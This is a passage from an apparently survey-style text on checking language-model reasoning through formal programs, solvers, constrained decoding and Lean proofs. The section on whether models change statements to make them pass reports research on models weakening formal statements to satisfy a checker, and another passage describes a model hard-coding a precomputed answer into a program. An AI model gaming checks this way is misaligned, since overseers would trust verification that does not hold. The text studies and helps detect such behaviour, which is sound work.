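Every larger order is one of these plus some extra boxes of 7. A checker with a rule for this kind of argument needs only seven small calculations and doesn't have to run Presburger's general method.

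The difficulty shifts to finding the proof. In first-order logic, no program can compute, from the length of a provable claim, an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. If one could, a program could decide whether any claim is provable by trying every proof up to that limit, but first-order logic is undecidable. A language model may therefore need a very long proof for a short claim.

A missing proof is also hard to interpret. If every claim that didn't follow had a certificate showing this, a program could search for a proof and a certificate at once and would always finish. That is impossible here, so some claims must have neither. When a prover stops without finding a proof, as Safe's does after 16 attempts, the system should record "no answer" rather than a refutation.

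### Limiting loops

A designer can also avoid the halting problem by allowing only loops that must end. A *bounded loop* fixes the number of repetitions before it starts:

```
left := 36;
repeat 7 times: left := sub(left, 1);
```

This program does the same as seven subtractions in a row. Every program with only bounded loops eventually finishes, but it may take a long time. Ten nested loops of 1,000 repetitions each would run the innermost step 10³⁰ times, so a practical checker still needs a time limit. Bounded loops are also awkward when the number of attempts a search will need isn't known in advance.

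*Total languages* are more flexible. They allow a function to call itself, but only if the checker can confirm that something gets smaller with each call and can't shrink forever. For example, a function could sum a list of numbers by adding the first number to the result of calling itself on the rest. The checker accepts this because the rest is always shorter than the list. In other cases, the programmer or model has to state what gets smaller, which serves as a certificate that the program ends.

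Proof assistants such as Lean require functions used in proofs to terminate. Under the Curry-Howard correspondence, a function is a proof of the claim its type expresses. A function that calls itself forever without returning could be given any type, so it would "prove" any claim.

Every program in a total language ends, but some programs that always end can't be written in it, such as an interpreter for the language itself. Deciding whether a program is correct for every input also remains impossible in general. For example, a function can take a number n, run some other program for n steps, and return 1 if that program has stopped and 0 otherwise. This function always ends, but checking that it returns 0 for every n requires deciding whether the other program runs forever, which is impossible in general.

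### Enforcing meaning as the model writes

Ordinary masking blocks tokens that would break the grammar. Masking can also enforce conditions on meaning, but the software then has to determine whether any completion of the unfinished program could satisfy them. This is easy for some conditions. In the pencil language, a mask with a list of defined names would block the `s` in `mul(boxes, eachs`, because no defined name begins with `eachs`.

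The problem gets harder when later text can change what earlier text means. Nagy, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give the example of `1 + myString` in *ChopChop*. As a finished program it would probably fail a type check, but the model may be about to write `1 + myString.length`, which adds two numbers. They point out that whether a valid completion exists is undecidable in general, even when checking each finished program is decidable.

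#### ChopChop: pruning the possible programs

ChopChop represents all possible completions at once. Suppose a prompt asks for a sum of odd numbers with an even total, and the model has written `1+2`. The software proceeds in four steps:

1. It notes that the 2 could be a complete number or the start of a longer one, such as 21.
2. It builds a structure that describes every program that could follow. The set is infinite, but the structure is finite because parts of it refer back to themselves.
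3. It applies user-written functions called *pruners*. One removes programs that contain even numbers, and another removes those with an odd total.
4. It tests whether any program is left.

If the next token is `+`, the 2 is complete and every continuation contains an even number, so the software rejects the token. If the next token is another 2, the model could still write `1+221`, so the software allows it.

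A pruner that removes too little may let the model run into a dead end, while one that removes too much makes some valid programs impossible to write. ChopChop checks every finished program before returning it, so removing too little wastes time but never leads to an invalid result. Nagy and colleagues also prove that if the pruner never blocks a prefix that has a valid completion, every valid program remains at least as likely as without pruning under two common sampling methods.

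The ChopChop evaluation used three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters at five levels of randomness. In one test, the models had to rewrite ten expressions in a small language as equivalent ones, where a list of rewrite rules defined equivalence. In the other, they wrote TypeScript functions for 72 tasks that fit the part of the language that ChopChop supports. We pooled the runs across models and levels of randomness to calculate the percentages in the table.

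| Method | Equivalent expression | TypeScript that compiles |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 17.3 | 72.3 |
| Grammar only | 26.0 | 60.3 |
| ChopChop | 82.7 | 86.3 |
| Mündler and colleagues' type checker | not tested | 95.8 |

For the runs in the first column, the prompt asked the models to mark where their code began and ended. Without these markers, ChopChop succeeded in 78.7% of runs and the other two methods succeeded in none.

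A grammar alone accepted some output that was obviously not code. One model began to write "Here is an equivalent refactored version", which the grammar accepted as a series of function calls. ChopChop blocked text like this for using names that the original expression doesn't contain.

The successes are more modest than they look, because a TypeScript function only had to compile, not solve the task, and in the other test an unchanged copy of the original expression would also have counted as equivalent. The grammar-only method did badly on TypeScript partly because its grammar covered only a fragment of the language and blocked programs that would have compiled. The type checker by Mündler and colleagues supports more of the language, and Nagy and colleagues attribute its higher score to this.

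ChopChop returned no valid TypeScript program in nearly 14% of runs. Each run had a limit of 150 seconds, and a model could get stuck even when a valid completion existed. In one program written with only the grammar enforced, the model declared a constant and later wrote code to change it. ChopChop would allow the declaration and block the change, but by then the code already written would rely on that change. Nagy and colleagues report that in such cases models often fill the rest of the output with blank lines, comments or deeply nested arithmetic.

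The checks added between 49 and 564 milliseconds per token on average, depending on the model, task and sampling randomness. On Nagy and colleagues' hardware, CodeLlama-13B takes 81 milliseconds to produce a token without constraints, and checking its TypeScript added 107 to 173 milliseconds, so generation took more than twice as long. Nagy and colleagues consider the added time a very small drawback. They describe their software as relatively unoptimised, and a faster syntax filter could remove some of the delay.

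#### AGDecode: asking a solver about unfinished programs

Some conditions depend on the values that variables could have when the program runs. For example, if a program divides 29 pencils equally among some friends, the division is safe only if an earlier step rules out zero friends. Maghera, Arya and colleagues (2026) argue in *AGDECODE* that ChopChop's structures handle such conditions badly because they need a separate symbol for each combination of values.

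AGDecode instead attaches *attributes* to each part of the program, such as its type, its value or the variables defined so far. Unwritten parts are holes with unknown attributes. Rules connect these attributes, for example by requiring a divisor to be nonzero. AGDecode turns the rules and holes into logical formulas, and Z3, a widely used solver, checks whether the holes can be filled so that the program is safe whenever it runs.

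The solver can return that a safe completion exists, that none exists, or "unknown". The software handles "unknown" in one of two ways. In *conservative mode*, it rejects the token, which never lets an unsafe program through but may block a safe one. In *speculative mode*, it accepts the token and checks again later, so the program isn't guaranteed to be safe until a later check succeeds. Maghera and colleagues prove that the method never accepts an unsafe program or blocks a safe one if the solver always gives the right answer, and they checked the core of this proof in Rocq. But no real solver can always answer, so the full guarantee can't be achieved for some conditions.

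They used AGDecode to enforce three rules in C programs: no division by zero, no use of uninitialised variables, and no use of pointers that may be null (pointing to no data). In one example, a model wrote a function that reads an array called `arr` after a line that stops the program if `arr` is null. When the researchers removed this line, AGDecode blocked the opening bracket in `arr[`. They report that the overhead was modest when the checks ran at regular boundaries in the program.

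#### Choosing a language that is easier to check

The designer can also simplify the language that the model writes. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* does this with sLua, a version of the programming language Lua that requires type declarations. The software divides the grammar into small pieces and fills in each one as the program grows. Where the program needs a text value, for example, the grammar lists only the variables and functions that can provide one. If several continuations are possible, a tree of parsers tracks them. The tree stays small because types come before the expressions that depend on them.

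The paper's method guarantees that every finished program uses names, types and available functions correctly, and that the model can still write every program that does so. With further restrictions on the language and careful design of the functions that scripts may call, it also guarantees that scripts finish without errors. The application was new rules for a video game, where a script has to work the first time because no programmer reviews it. A script that passes every check could still make the game dull or unfair.

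The software saves time by letting the model propose a token and looking for another only if the first is invalid. In the paper's tests, this was more than three times as fast as two methods that work out all the valid tokens in advance, because the rules change after nearly every segment of the program. ChopChop's results also suggest that proposing first is efficient, since 96.4% of the tokens in its TypeScript programs passed on the first try.

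### What a richer logic costs the model

Even when a checker can handle a richer logic, the model still has to reason in it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, measured how this affects training. They generated logic problems with made-up words, each with four possible conclusions, only one of which followed from the facts. They could vary the depth of the proof (the number of sequential inferences) separately from the logic it needed.

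They trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning and counted the steps it took to answer 90% of new problems correctly. For each logic, the number of steps T grew as a power of the depth D:

```
T = a × D^γ
```

The exponent γ was 1.05 when the rules used only "if". Adding "and" raised it to 1.67, and adding "not" raised it to 1.77. With "or" and "for all" as well, it reached 2.60. Doubling the depth therefore required about twice as much training in the simplest logic, but about six times as much in the richest.

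The worst-case results for the ladder can't explain this rise, because Wang and colleagues built their problems so that a program with the right method could solve each one in time proportional to the length of its proof. The exponents also depend on how the model is trained. When the depth increased gradually during training, γ for the richest logic fell from 2.60 to 2.30.

The experiment varied the logic of the problems but not the language of the output, since the model read the problems in English and had to give only the correct conclusion. It therefore doesn't directly measure the drawbacks of a richer explanation language. Training on the richest logic raised the model's average score on eight mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks from 49.4% to 60.1%, while the two simplest settings levelled off at around 52%. A model might therefore gain from practising in a rich logic even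 if it later writes its explanations in a simple one.

### A deliberately small language for small models

In *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models*, Ramírez and Alvarez (2026) chose a restricted language so that a model on a laptop could write it reliably. They argue that full first-order logic has brittle syntax and requires a small model to make too many decisions about meaning.

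The language describes a fixed, finite list of items. A program can state that one item comes before another, that all items of one type come before all items of another, or that an item has a fixed position. It can't refer to items outside the list or build new ones with functions. The test problems had at most seven items, and so at most 5,040 possible orders. The solver could try them all and took only a few milliseconds per problem.

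The model translates the question once and cites the words that support each constraint. Software then looks for errors, such as a constraint that contradicts the cited words, and repairs some of them using fixed rules before running the solver. The table shows the percentage of right answers on two sets of 120 problems. *Position* problems include statements such as "finished second", and *type* problems include rules about whole groups.

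| Model and problems | Direct answer | Vote over five answers | Solver without repair | Solver with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, position | 31.7 | 28.3 | 27.5 | 93.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, type | 85.0 | 83.3 | 75.0 | 81.7 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B, position | 35.0 | 35.0 | 10.8 | 37.5 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B, type | 40.8 | 43.3 | 57.5 | 60.8 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning, type | 18.3 | 13.3 | 0.8 | 4.2 |

The language alone didn't produce the impressive result in the first row. Without the repair step, Qwen did slightly worse using the same language than it did answering directly. The test also favoured the method because Ramírez and Alvarez kept only problems that fit the language and that fixed rules could translate. Some of the gain may therefore come from how well the repair rules parse the English text. On the type problems, Qwen's direct answers were cheaper and slightly more accurate.

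A language can also be too limited to express some problems. When Ramírez and Alvarez gave the solver correct translations, it solved all of the position problems with the full language but only 20.8% after they removed fixed positions from the language. The full language was therefore expressive enough, and its solver always finished, so the remaining errors came from the translation. After repair, Qwen's programs contained 98% of the constraints they should have had, while Gemma's contained 50%.

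## Does the program say what the question says?

Ramírez and Alvarez's solver worked just as well on Gemma's incomplete translations as on correct ones, but the incomplete translations often described a different problem from the one in the question.

Even a perfect checker can confirm only that the conclusion follows from the premises in the program, but the user wants to know whether it follows from what the question states.

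### Three ways to verify a wrong answer

Suppose a question asks for the smallest number of boxes of 12 that gives at least 30 pencils and lets five friends share them equally. A model may omit the second condition:

```
question:  12x >= 30, and 5 divides 12x     smallest x = 5
program:   12x >= 30                        smallest x = 3
```

Three boxes satisfy everything in the program, so the checker accepts the answer, but five friends can't share 36 pencils equally.

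A model can also add an assumption that contains the answer. For the original pencil problem, it might write:

```
premises:    total = 3 * 12,  left = 43
conclusion:  left = 43
```

The conclusion is one of the premises, so the proof is valid, and it would be just as valid with any other number.

The premises can also contradict each other. Suppose Ana has more than five pencils and Ben has fewer than three, but the model uses x for both numbers. No number is greater than 5 and less than 3, and a valid proof can then reach any conclusion:

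```
1  x > 5                  premise
2  x < 3                  premise
3  not (x > 5)            from 2
4  x > 5 or 29 = 43       from 1
5  29 = 43                from 3 and 4
```

Line 4 is valid because an "or" claim needs only one true part. Line 5 is valid because line 3 rules out the first part of line 4. Logicians call such a proof *vacuous*. To test whether C follows from T, a solver looks for values that make T true and C false. If none exist, C follows. When T contradicts itself, no such values exist for any C, so the solver also finds that every C follows.

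How much harm each error does depends on what the program asks for. The table assumes that the rest of the translation is right.

| Error | Program asks for values that fit | Program asks whether a conclusion follows |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted constraint | Can return values that break the omitted rule | Can miss a conclusion that does follow |
| Added assumption | Can miss values that fit the question | Can confirm a conclusion that doesn't follow |
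| Contradictory premises | Returns no values | Confirms every conclusion |

Omissions are therefore most dangerous when a program searches for a plan, and added assumptions are most dangerous when it proves a claim. A misread constraint can do both kinds of harm because it omits a condition in the question and adds a different one.

### Writing the problem for a solver or solving it directly

*A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make such errors on 100 problems from each of four sets: scheduling a meeting around people's calendars, planning a trip between cities, arranging to meet friends across San Francisco, and solving logic grid puzzles. Four of the six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, had been trained to reason at length.

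Each model either solved the problem directly or wrote a program to solve it, in ordinary Python or with the Z3 solver. If the program crashed or found no plan, the model could revise it up to five times. For the three planning tasks, the researchers wrote out every constraint by hand and counted a plan as correct if it satisfied them all.

Writing a program gave worse results than solving directly in 12 of the 16 combinations of reasoning model and dataset, and in 4 of the 8 for the other two models. (The paper's abstract gives the total as 15, not 16.) Models that wrote programs also did worse on harder problems. With Python and revisions, accuracy on the 20% of problems with the most constraints was less than half the accuracy on the 20% with the fewest in 10 of 12 combinations. One would expect a solver to help most with problems that have many constraints, since each added constraint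 takes only a little more code but can make the search much harder.

Revision removed most crashes and most cases where the solver found no plan. It couldn't correct wrong plans, because nothing signalled that they were wrong. One of the trip questions shows the difference. A traveller has seven days and wants to spend four in Madrid, three in Dublin and two in Tallinn, with a workshop in Tallinn on days 6 and 7. Direct flights connect only Madrid with Dublin and Dublin with Tallinn.

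The stays add up to nine days, so a plan exists only if each travel day counts for both cities, which the question doesn't state. If the model writes a program that requires the stays to add up to seven, the constraints contradict each other, so the solver finds no plan and the model gets another try. If the program instead leaves out the workshop, the solver may return a plan that puts the traveller in Tallinn on days 1 and 2. That plan fits every constraint in the program, so the model isn't asked to revise it.

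Amonkar and colleagues examined 80 programs by hand, half from Qwen3 and half from GPT-5. Most of the errors of meaning they counted were constraints that the model had included but got wrong (95% for Qwen3), although in their conclusion they blame missing constraints and faulty logic. One program set meeting hours as 9 to 16 instead of 9 to 18, which can only rule out valid plans. Another treated a start time as an end time, which can produce a meeting that clashes with someone's calendar.

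Some programs did not encode the problem at all. DeepSeek-R1 worked out an itinerary in its reasoning, then wrote a Python program that only printed it, with no constraints and no search. This is the `left = 43` error in a longer program. Such a program runs without error and its answer may be right, but running it does not check the answer. Fewer than half of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning chains and fewer than three quarters of Qwen3's were mainly about writing the code. Many of the others tried to solve the problem first. The prompt may have encouraged this, since it included an instruction to begin by reasoning towards a general solution method.

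### Predicting errors from the variation between programs

If a model misreads a question only some of the time, the programs it writes over several attempts at that question should differ. *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses this variation to predict which answers are wrong. The programs are in SMT-LIB, a standard input language for solvers such as Z3.

A *probabilistic grammar* is an ordinary grammar with a function p that gives each rule a probability, so that the probabilities of all the rules for one placeholder sum to 1. The probability of a derivation is the product of the probabilities of the rules in it. If a string has several derivations, its probability is the sum of their probabilities.

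To fit such a grammar, the software parses many programs for the same question and counts the rules they use. If C(r) is the number of times rule r appears and C(A) is the number of times any rule for its placeholder A appears, then

```
p(r) = C(r) / C(A)
```

Suppose a model writes ten pencil programs. All ten multiply 3 by 12, then eight subtract the 7 and two add it. The placeholder Op appears 20 times, which gives

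```
p(mul) = 10/20 = 0.5     p(sub) = 8/20 = 0.4     p(add) = 2/20 = 0.1
```

The *entropy* of a placeholder measures how unpredictable its rules are:

```
H(Op) = − Σ p(r) log₂ p(r) = 1.36 bits
```

The entropy would be 1.00 bit if all ten programs had subtracted and 1.50 bits if they had split evenly. Grammar entropy averages this over all placeholders, with more weight on those that appear more often. A high value is a warning that the model's formalisation of the question is uncertain.

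The example also shows two weaknesses. If all ten programs add the 7, the entropy is again 1.00 bit, so entropy doesn't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. The fitted grammar ignores order, so it gives subtracting and then multiplying the same probability as the reverse, although none of the ten programs subtracted before multiplying.

#### How much accuracy the translation costs

Ganguly and colleagues first compared answers in ordinary language with answers from the solver, using five models and four datasets. On FOLIO, the expert-written logic problems, the models scored 90% to 95% in ordinary language but only 50% to 73% with the solver. On ProofWriter, where the question states every rule, using the solver raised Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite's score from 40.6% to 75.4% but lowered DeepSeek-v3's from 80.6% to 58.0%.

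Gemini 2.0 Flash wrongly accepted all 42 of the false FOLIO statements in its solver runs. A program that gives the solver the wrong test could cause this, even if its premises are perfect. If the program checks only whether the premises T and the statement C can be true together, a positive result shows that C is possible but not that it follows from T. Ganguly and colleagues mention earlier evidence that models tend to write tests of this kind, but they don't establish that this tendency explains Gemini's result.

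#### How well the warnings work

They then tested 25 measures of uncertainty, including grammar entropy and how often the sampled programs gave the same answer. They also trained a small classifier on all the measures. The table shows the percentage of the system's answers that were wrong and, in brackets, the percentage of questions it declined. We calculated the first two figures in the second column from the reported reductions.

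| Model and dataset | Answer everything | Grammar entropy | Agreement between programs | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, StrategyQA | 22.0 | 18.9 (5) | 15.3 (15) | 15.6 (10) |
| DeepSeek-v3, StrategyQA | 37.0 | 34.7 (5) | 34.4 (10) | 33.7 (5) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, ProofWriter | 18.7 | 16.7 (45) | 10.6 (20) | 16.0 (5) |
| o3-mini, ProofWriter | 1.1 | 0.0 (10) | 0.0 (15) | 0.0 (5) |

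With the classifier, the error rate fell by 29%, 9%, 15% and 100%. The 100% drop is much less impressive than it looks because the method removed only one error: an error rate of 1.06% fits one wrong answer out of 94. Declining a tenth of the questions at random would have a 10% chance of catching that error, and with 25 measures, some would probably catch it by luck.

The other results are more informative but modest. On StrategyQA, a set of questions that need general knowledge, checking whether o3-mini's programs gave the same answer worked about as well as the classifier. For Gemini, this check removed more errors than the classifier but also left more questions unanswered. The researchers seem to have chosen each cut-off because it worked best on these same questions, so results on new ones would probably be worse.

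Still, the variation between programs contains information that the model's token probabilities mostly lack. The paper makes this comparison for DeepSeek-v3, the only model with token probabilities available. It measures how often a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one, where 50% is chance. Token-based measures scored 52% to 70% across the four datasets. On StrategyQA, the best token-based measure scored 62% and grammar entropy scored 71%.

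### Compiling in Lean and agreeing with people

Proof assistants don't close this gap. In *ForEx*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to identify logical fallacies in 107 statements about climate change. For each fallacy they named, the models explained their choice and sketched the explanation in Lean. If the code didn't compile, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to repair it up to four times, with instructions not to change the underlying argument.

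One statement was "There's very strange things going on on planet Earth right now." A simplified version of the Lean program is:

```
rule:        if the evidence is vague, the claim lacks specificity
             and it draws a broad conclusion,
             then the claim is a faulty generalisation
premises:    the evidence is vague
             the claim lacks specificity
             the claim draws a broad conclusion
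conclusion:  the claim is a faulty generalisation
```

Lean accepts the proof, but the model supplied both the rule and the premises. The model could support another label equally well by writing another rule. Huang and colleagues note that Lean's acceptance means only that the conclusion follows from what the model encoded.

They therefore record separately whether the program compiles and whether the label matches a human annotator's. The table shows how many labels fall into each of the four combinations for five of the 15 model settings. We calculated the counts from the reported percentages.

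| Model | Compiles, agrees | Compiles, disagrees | Fails, agrees | Fails, disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52 | 161 | 2 | 12 |
| GPT-5 | 52 | 231 | 1 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 54 | 174 | 0 | 8 |
| Qwen3 235B, no thinking | 58 | 187 | 3 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no thinking | 49 | 177 | 5 | 17 |

Claude's labels agreed with the annotators' 23.8% of the time overall and 24.4% of the time when the program compiled. Knowing that Lean accepted a program therefore barely helped the user predict whether a person would agree with the label. The last column also includes answers that a statement contained no fallacy, which account for 6 of Claude's 12.

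Low agreement doesn't mean the models were usually wrong. They could name up to three fallacies per statement, but 72% of the statements had only one human label, so many of the models' labels were bound to differ from the annotators'. Some human labels are also hard to understand without context. The annotators found an "intentional fallacy" in a sentence that only reported where someone works, and 14 of the 15 model settings found none. The experiment is therefore better evidence that compiling is easy than that the models' labels were wrong.

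### Choosing a language that models translate into well

The target language affects how often translation succeeds. In *Do Large Language Models Excel in Complex Logical Reasoning with Formal Language?*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested models on 66 tasks. The models answered in ordinary language or wrote Python, Z3 code or code for a simpler constraint solver, and they had up to three attempts to correct a program. The table shows the percentage of right answers and, in brackets, our estimates of accuracy among the programs that ran.

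| Model | Ordinary language | Python | Z3 | Constraint format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.7 | 64.0 (70) | 54.5 (62) | 53.0 (63) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 63.4 | 54.0 (63) | 42.5 (53) | 43.0 (57) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.3 | 37.0 (47) | 33.0 (47) | 25.0 (48) |

For the smallest model, the three formal languages differed only in how often the programs ran, since just under half of the programs that ran were right in each language. Fewer syntax errors would therefore help this model with the constraint format, but a large share of valid programs would probably still be wrong. The larger models also made fewer errors of meaning in Python, perhaps because their training data contained much more of it. Python also did better in Amonkar and colleagues' tests, beating Z3 in 15 of 24 combinations even though the problems suited Z3.

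The best language also varied with the task. GPT-4o did best with Z3 on formal fallacies and with Python on sorting words and matching nested brackets. It did best with the constraint format on puzzles from a law school admission test, and with ordinary language on tasks involving humour or style.

Training can reduce the differences. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on GPT-4o programs that ran and gave the right answer. The model's score in the constraint format rose from 20% to 37%, and the share of its programs that ran rose from 52% to 68%. Filtering by answer would also have kept mistranslated programs that happened to give the right answer, so the training data may have contained some of the errors described here.

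In *Intermediate Languages Matter*, Beiser, Penz and Musliu (2025) compared four logical languages using seven models. Average accuracy on two sets of made-up logic problems was 45.8% with Pyke, a language of if-then rules, and 53.9% with answer set programming, another rule language. Two notations for first-order logic scored 60.4% and 65.3%. The same prover solved the problems in both notations, so the five-point gap between them reflects only how the models wrote the formulas, and it is small enough to be chance.

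The ranking of languages changed from model to model. Llama-8B scored 54.9% with one of the first-order notations and 6.8% with answer set programming, while DeepSeek-32B did best with answer set programming. For the full DeepSeek-R1, the length limit mattered more than the language. Its score with one notation rose from 20.9% to 80.3% when the limit increased from 2,048 to 20,480 tokens. A designer should therefore test candidate languages on the model and tasks they will use.

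### Do models change the statement to make it pass?

The errors so far could all be accidents, but a model could also learn to write statements that are easy to prove, especially when it can keep revising them until the checker accepts them. In ForEx, 36.7% of the programs compiled at first, and 98.7% did after four rounds of repair. Huang and colleagues don't measure whether the repairs changed the arguments.

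*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) looked for this behaviour in 303 logic problems and found no systematic exploitation when two models wrote the formal statement and its proof together in Lean. The models' definite answers were right 94% to 98% of the time, and most errors came from programs that represented the question faithfully.

The study found that having one stage write the statement and another prove it moved the unfaithful translations elsewhere instead of removing them. Current detection methods also miss some kinds of unfaithful translation, according to the study. The result is reassuring about ordinary prompting, but it doesn't cover models trained for a long time with the checker's verdict as the reward. Some developers already guard against the problem in their prompts. For example, the instructions in *AIProver* (2026) forbid the model to weaken a statement or add hypotheses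 that make it trivial.

### What each remedy can detect

VeryTrace extracts the constraints from the question before translating the reasoning, to prevent omissions. The remedies below check for errors after the model has written the program.

| Remedy | Omitted constraint | Added assumption | Contradictory premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability test | Only if the question should have one solution | Only if it causes a contradiction | Yes, if the solver finishes |
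| Independent formalisations | If another version includes it | If another version lacks it | If another version is consistent |
| Translation back | If the comparison reveals the gap | If the comparison reveals the extra claim | Sometimes |
| Human review | If the reviewer compares it with the question | Usually, if the assumption is visible | Easy in short programs, harder in long ones |

A *satisfiability test* removes the conclusion and uses the solver to check whether all the premises can be true together. It catches contradictory premises such as x > 5 and x < 3, and it usually takes little compute, so there is little reason to leave it out of a system that proves conclusions. In an undecidable logic, however, the test may never finish.

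The same solver can sometimes reveal an omission. If a puzzle should have exactly one solution, the solver can search for a second one, and if it finds one, the program is missing a constraint. Neither test detects a hard-coded answer, but changing the input may. If someone changes the 7 in the pencil problem to 8 and the program still returns 29, its answer doesn't depend on the number of pencils given away.

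Solvers can also test single steps. *FaithformBench* (2026) shows that a formalised step is false by finding a counterexample, a set of values that makes its premises true and its conclusion false. If the original step is known to be valid, a counterexample points to a mistranslation. It is more informative than a failed proof, which can have other causes.

*Independent formalisations* are separate translations of the same question by several models or several runs. Comparing only their answers takes little compute, but two different programs can give the same answer by coincidence. If the programs use the same names, a solver can also look for values that satisfy one program's premises but not the other's. Any such values show exactly where the translations differ.

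This catches occasional slips much better than shared misreadings, and different models tend to choose the same wrong answer here too. In ForEx, all 15 model settings called one statement about falling air pollution a faulty generalisation, while the human annotator had labelled it an ad hominem attack, and the models' agreement couldn't show which label was right.

*Translation back* has a model describe the program in ordinary language, so that a person or another model can compare the description with the question. HERMES does this before it tries to prove a statement. The description should come from a model that hasn't seen the question, because a model that has seen it could add a constraint that the program leaves out. The description must also keep the program's mistakes. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) gives its paraphrasing model a suitable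 instruction, to preserve the original even if it is wrong.

Variable names can make this kind of check unreliable. If a program has a variable called `shared_equally` but no formula that requires equal shares, the description may still mention equal shares. A judge can instead compare the program directly with the question. *Magenta* (2026) tells its judge not to solve the problem, and to accept a statement that faithfully encodes a wrong answer. In principle, this keeps the judge's view of the right answer from affecting its verdict on the translation. The judge is still a language model, so its verdict has the weaknesses of any audit by a second model.

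*Human review* can in principle catch every error in the table, and the work is manageable if the program states all its assumptions openly. The prompts in *Algebraic World Model* (2026) require the model to write any unproved premise as an explicit hypothesis instead of hiding it in a definition. They also have it run a Lean command that lists the axioms a proof depends on. In ForEx's example, that command would list the rule about faulty generalisations but not the three premises, which appear in the theorem. A reviewer therefore has to read both the list and the theorem.

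Reviewers also need to know the language well. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and a formula that looks like ordinary subtraction can mean something else. *AIProver* warns its model that a statement that uses the wrong kind of number can pass the type check and still be unfaithful. *MathAdv* (2026) has both a second model and a human expert check each formal statement against the original problem. This comparison matters most for catching omissions, because a program with a missing constraint can look complete to someone who reads only the program.

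## Does a checked program show how the model reached its answer?

Suppose a reviewer finds that the pencil program matches the question, and every step in the program is valid. The reviewer then knows why 29 is the correct answer, but not why the model gave that answer.

### A good reason may not be the model's reason

A *justification* gives sound reasons to accept an answer, whereas a *faithful* explanation reflects what actually produced it. Suppose a model is asked how many pencils remain from three boxes of 12 after 7 are given away. It could reach 29 by noticing that two boxes stay full and the third has 5 left, then write a program that multiplies 3 by 12 and subtracts 7. The program justifies the answer but isn't faithful, because the model got there another way. If the model instead miscalculates 3 × 12 as 38 and answers 31, a program containing that error may be faithful, but it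 doesn't justify the answer.

A justification is enough for someone who only needs to know how many pencils are left, or whether a theorem is true. Faithfulness matters more to someone who wants to predict the model's behaviour on other questions or find out what influenced a decision. Suppose a lender's rules allow it to refuse anyone whose income is below a threshold, and a model applies this rule only to applicants from one district. Every refusal has a valid derivation from the applicant's income, but no derivation mentions the district.

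### Three ways to connect a program to an answer

How much a program reveals about the answer depends on how the system connects the two.

| Arrangement | What the program causes | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Software runs the program and returns the result | The answer | Why the model wrote this program |
| The model writes the program, then the answer | Possibly the answer, because the model can read the program while answering | Whether the model used the program, and why it wrote this one |
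| The model answers, then writes the program | Nothing, because the answer is already fixed | Whether the program resembles what produced the answer |

A model that reasons in hidden text may already have the answer when it starts writing the program, even if the program comes before the answer in the visible text. This can also happen when software runs the program. In the travel program, for example, DeepSeek-R1 wrote code that only printed an itinerary it had already worked out.

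#### When software runs the program

If an interpreter evaluates `3 * 12 - 7` and the system returns the result, the expression determines the answer, whatever the model wrote earlier. But the model could still write the answer directly into the program instead of having the program compute it.

*Vis2State* (2026) tests whether programs that answer questions about images are just returning a stored answer. Each program takes a structured description of an image as input. The researchers took programs that had given the right answer and made one change to the input that should alter the answer and another that should not, without changing the program or calling the model again. Separate reference programs confirmed the right answers. The saved programs usually responded correctly to both changes, so most weren't just returning a stored answer.

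*Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues, 2026) compares rules that a model states with rules that software runs. A Bongard problem shows six images that fit a concept and six that don't, and the solver has to find a rule that separates them. A model may state that the rule is "spirals" but sort new images by some other feature. If it writes the rule as a Python program that sorts the images, a reviewer can see which feature decided each case.

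In one test, the models received the correct rule and ten labelled images, then had to classify two more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right 83.5% of the time when it reasoned in ordinary language, 82.1% with programs and 86.5% with both. For GPT-4o, the figures were 77.5%, 72.7% and 79.0%. Claude did better with programs on spatial problems (79.2% vs. 74.4%) and with ordinary language on problems about numbers (87.8% vs. 75.6%). When the system also had to find the rule, combining the two raised Claude's score from 44 to 51 of 99 problems, while people averaged 47.

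These scores measure accuracy, not faithfulness. Langenfeld and colleagues argue that a model's stated rules may not govern its predictions, but they don't measure how often this happens. The combined system uses ordinary-language reasoning whenever no program classifies at least 90% of the labelled images correctly, so some of its answers don't come from a program.

Running a program does not explain how the system arrived at it. A program that separates elongated shapes from compact ones needs a numerical cut-off, which the system finds by searching for the value that best fits the labelled images. This cut-off helps determine every later answer, but the only reason for it is that it fitted the examples. For another problem, the system chose the rule that no shape appears at the bottom centre of the image, and both human raters marked that rule wrong.

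#### When the model writes the program first

If the model writes the answer itself after the program, it can use the program or ignore it. Researchers test this by changing a step and measuring the effect on the answer. *LIFT* (2025) defines the influence of a step as a difference in log-probability:

```
influence = log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r′)
```

Here q is the question, r is the original reasoning, r′ is the same reasoning with one step changed, and a is the original answer. Suppose a model gives 29 a probability of 0.95 after the correct pencil program. If changing 36 to 38 lowers that probability to 0.05, the influence is log 19, or about 2.9. If the change lowers the probability only to 0.90, the influence is about 0.05, and the model probably got the answer from somewhere else.

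A high score can also be misleading. If the model recalled 29, wrote it on the last line and then copied it into the answer, changing the last line would change the answer, even though the model didn't use the calculation above it. *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes a method that replaces one step and has the model rewrite all the later steps. If the replaced step now reads `total = 38`, a model that relies on its program should then write 31. A model that still arrives at 29 may have had the answer already, or it may have noticed the mistake and silently corrected it.

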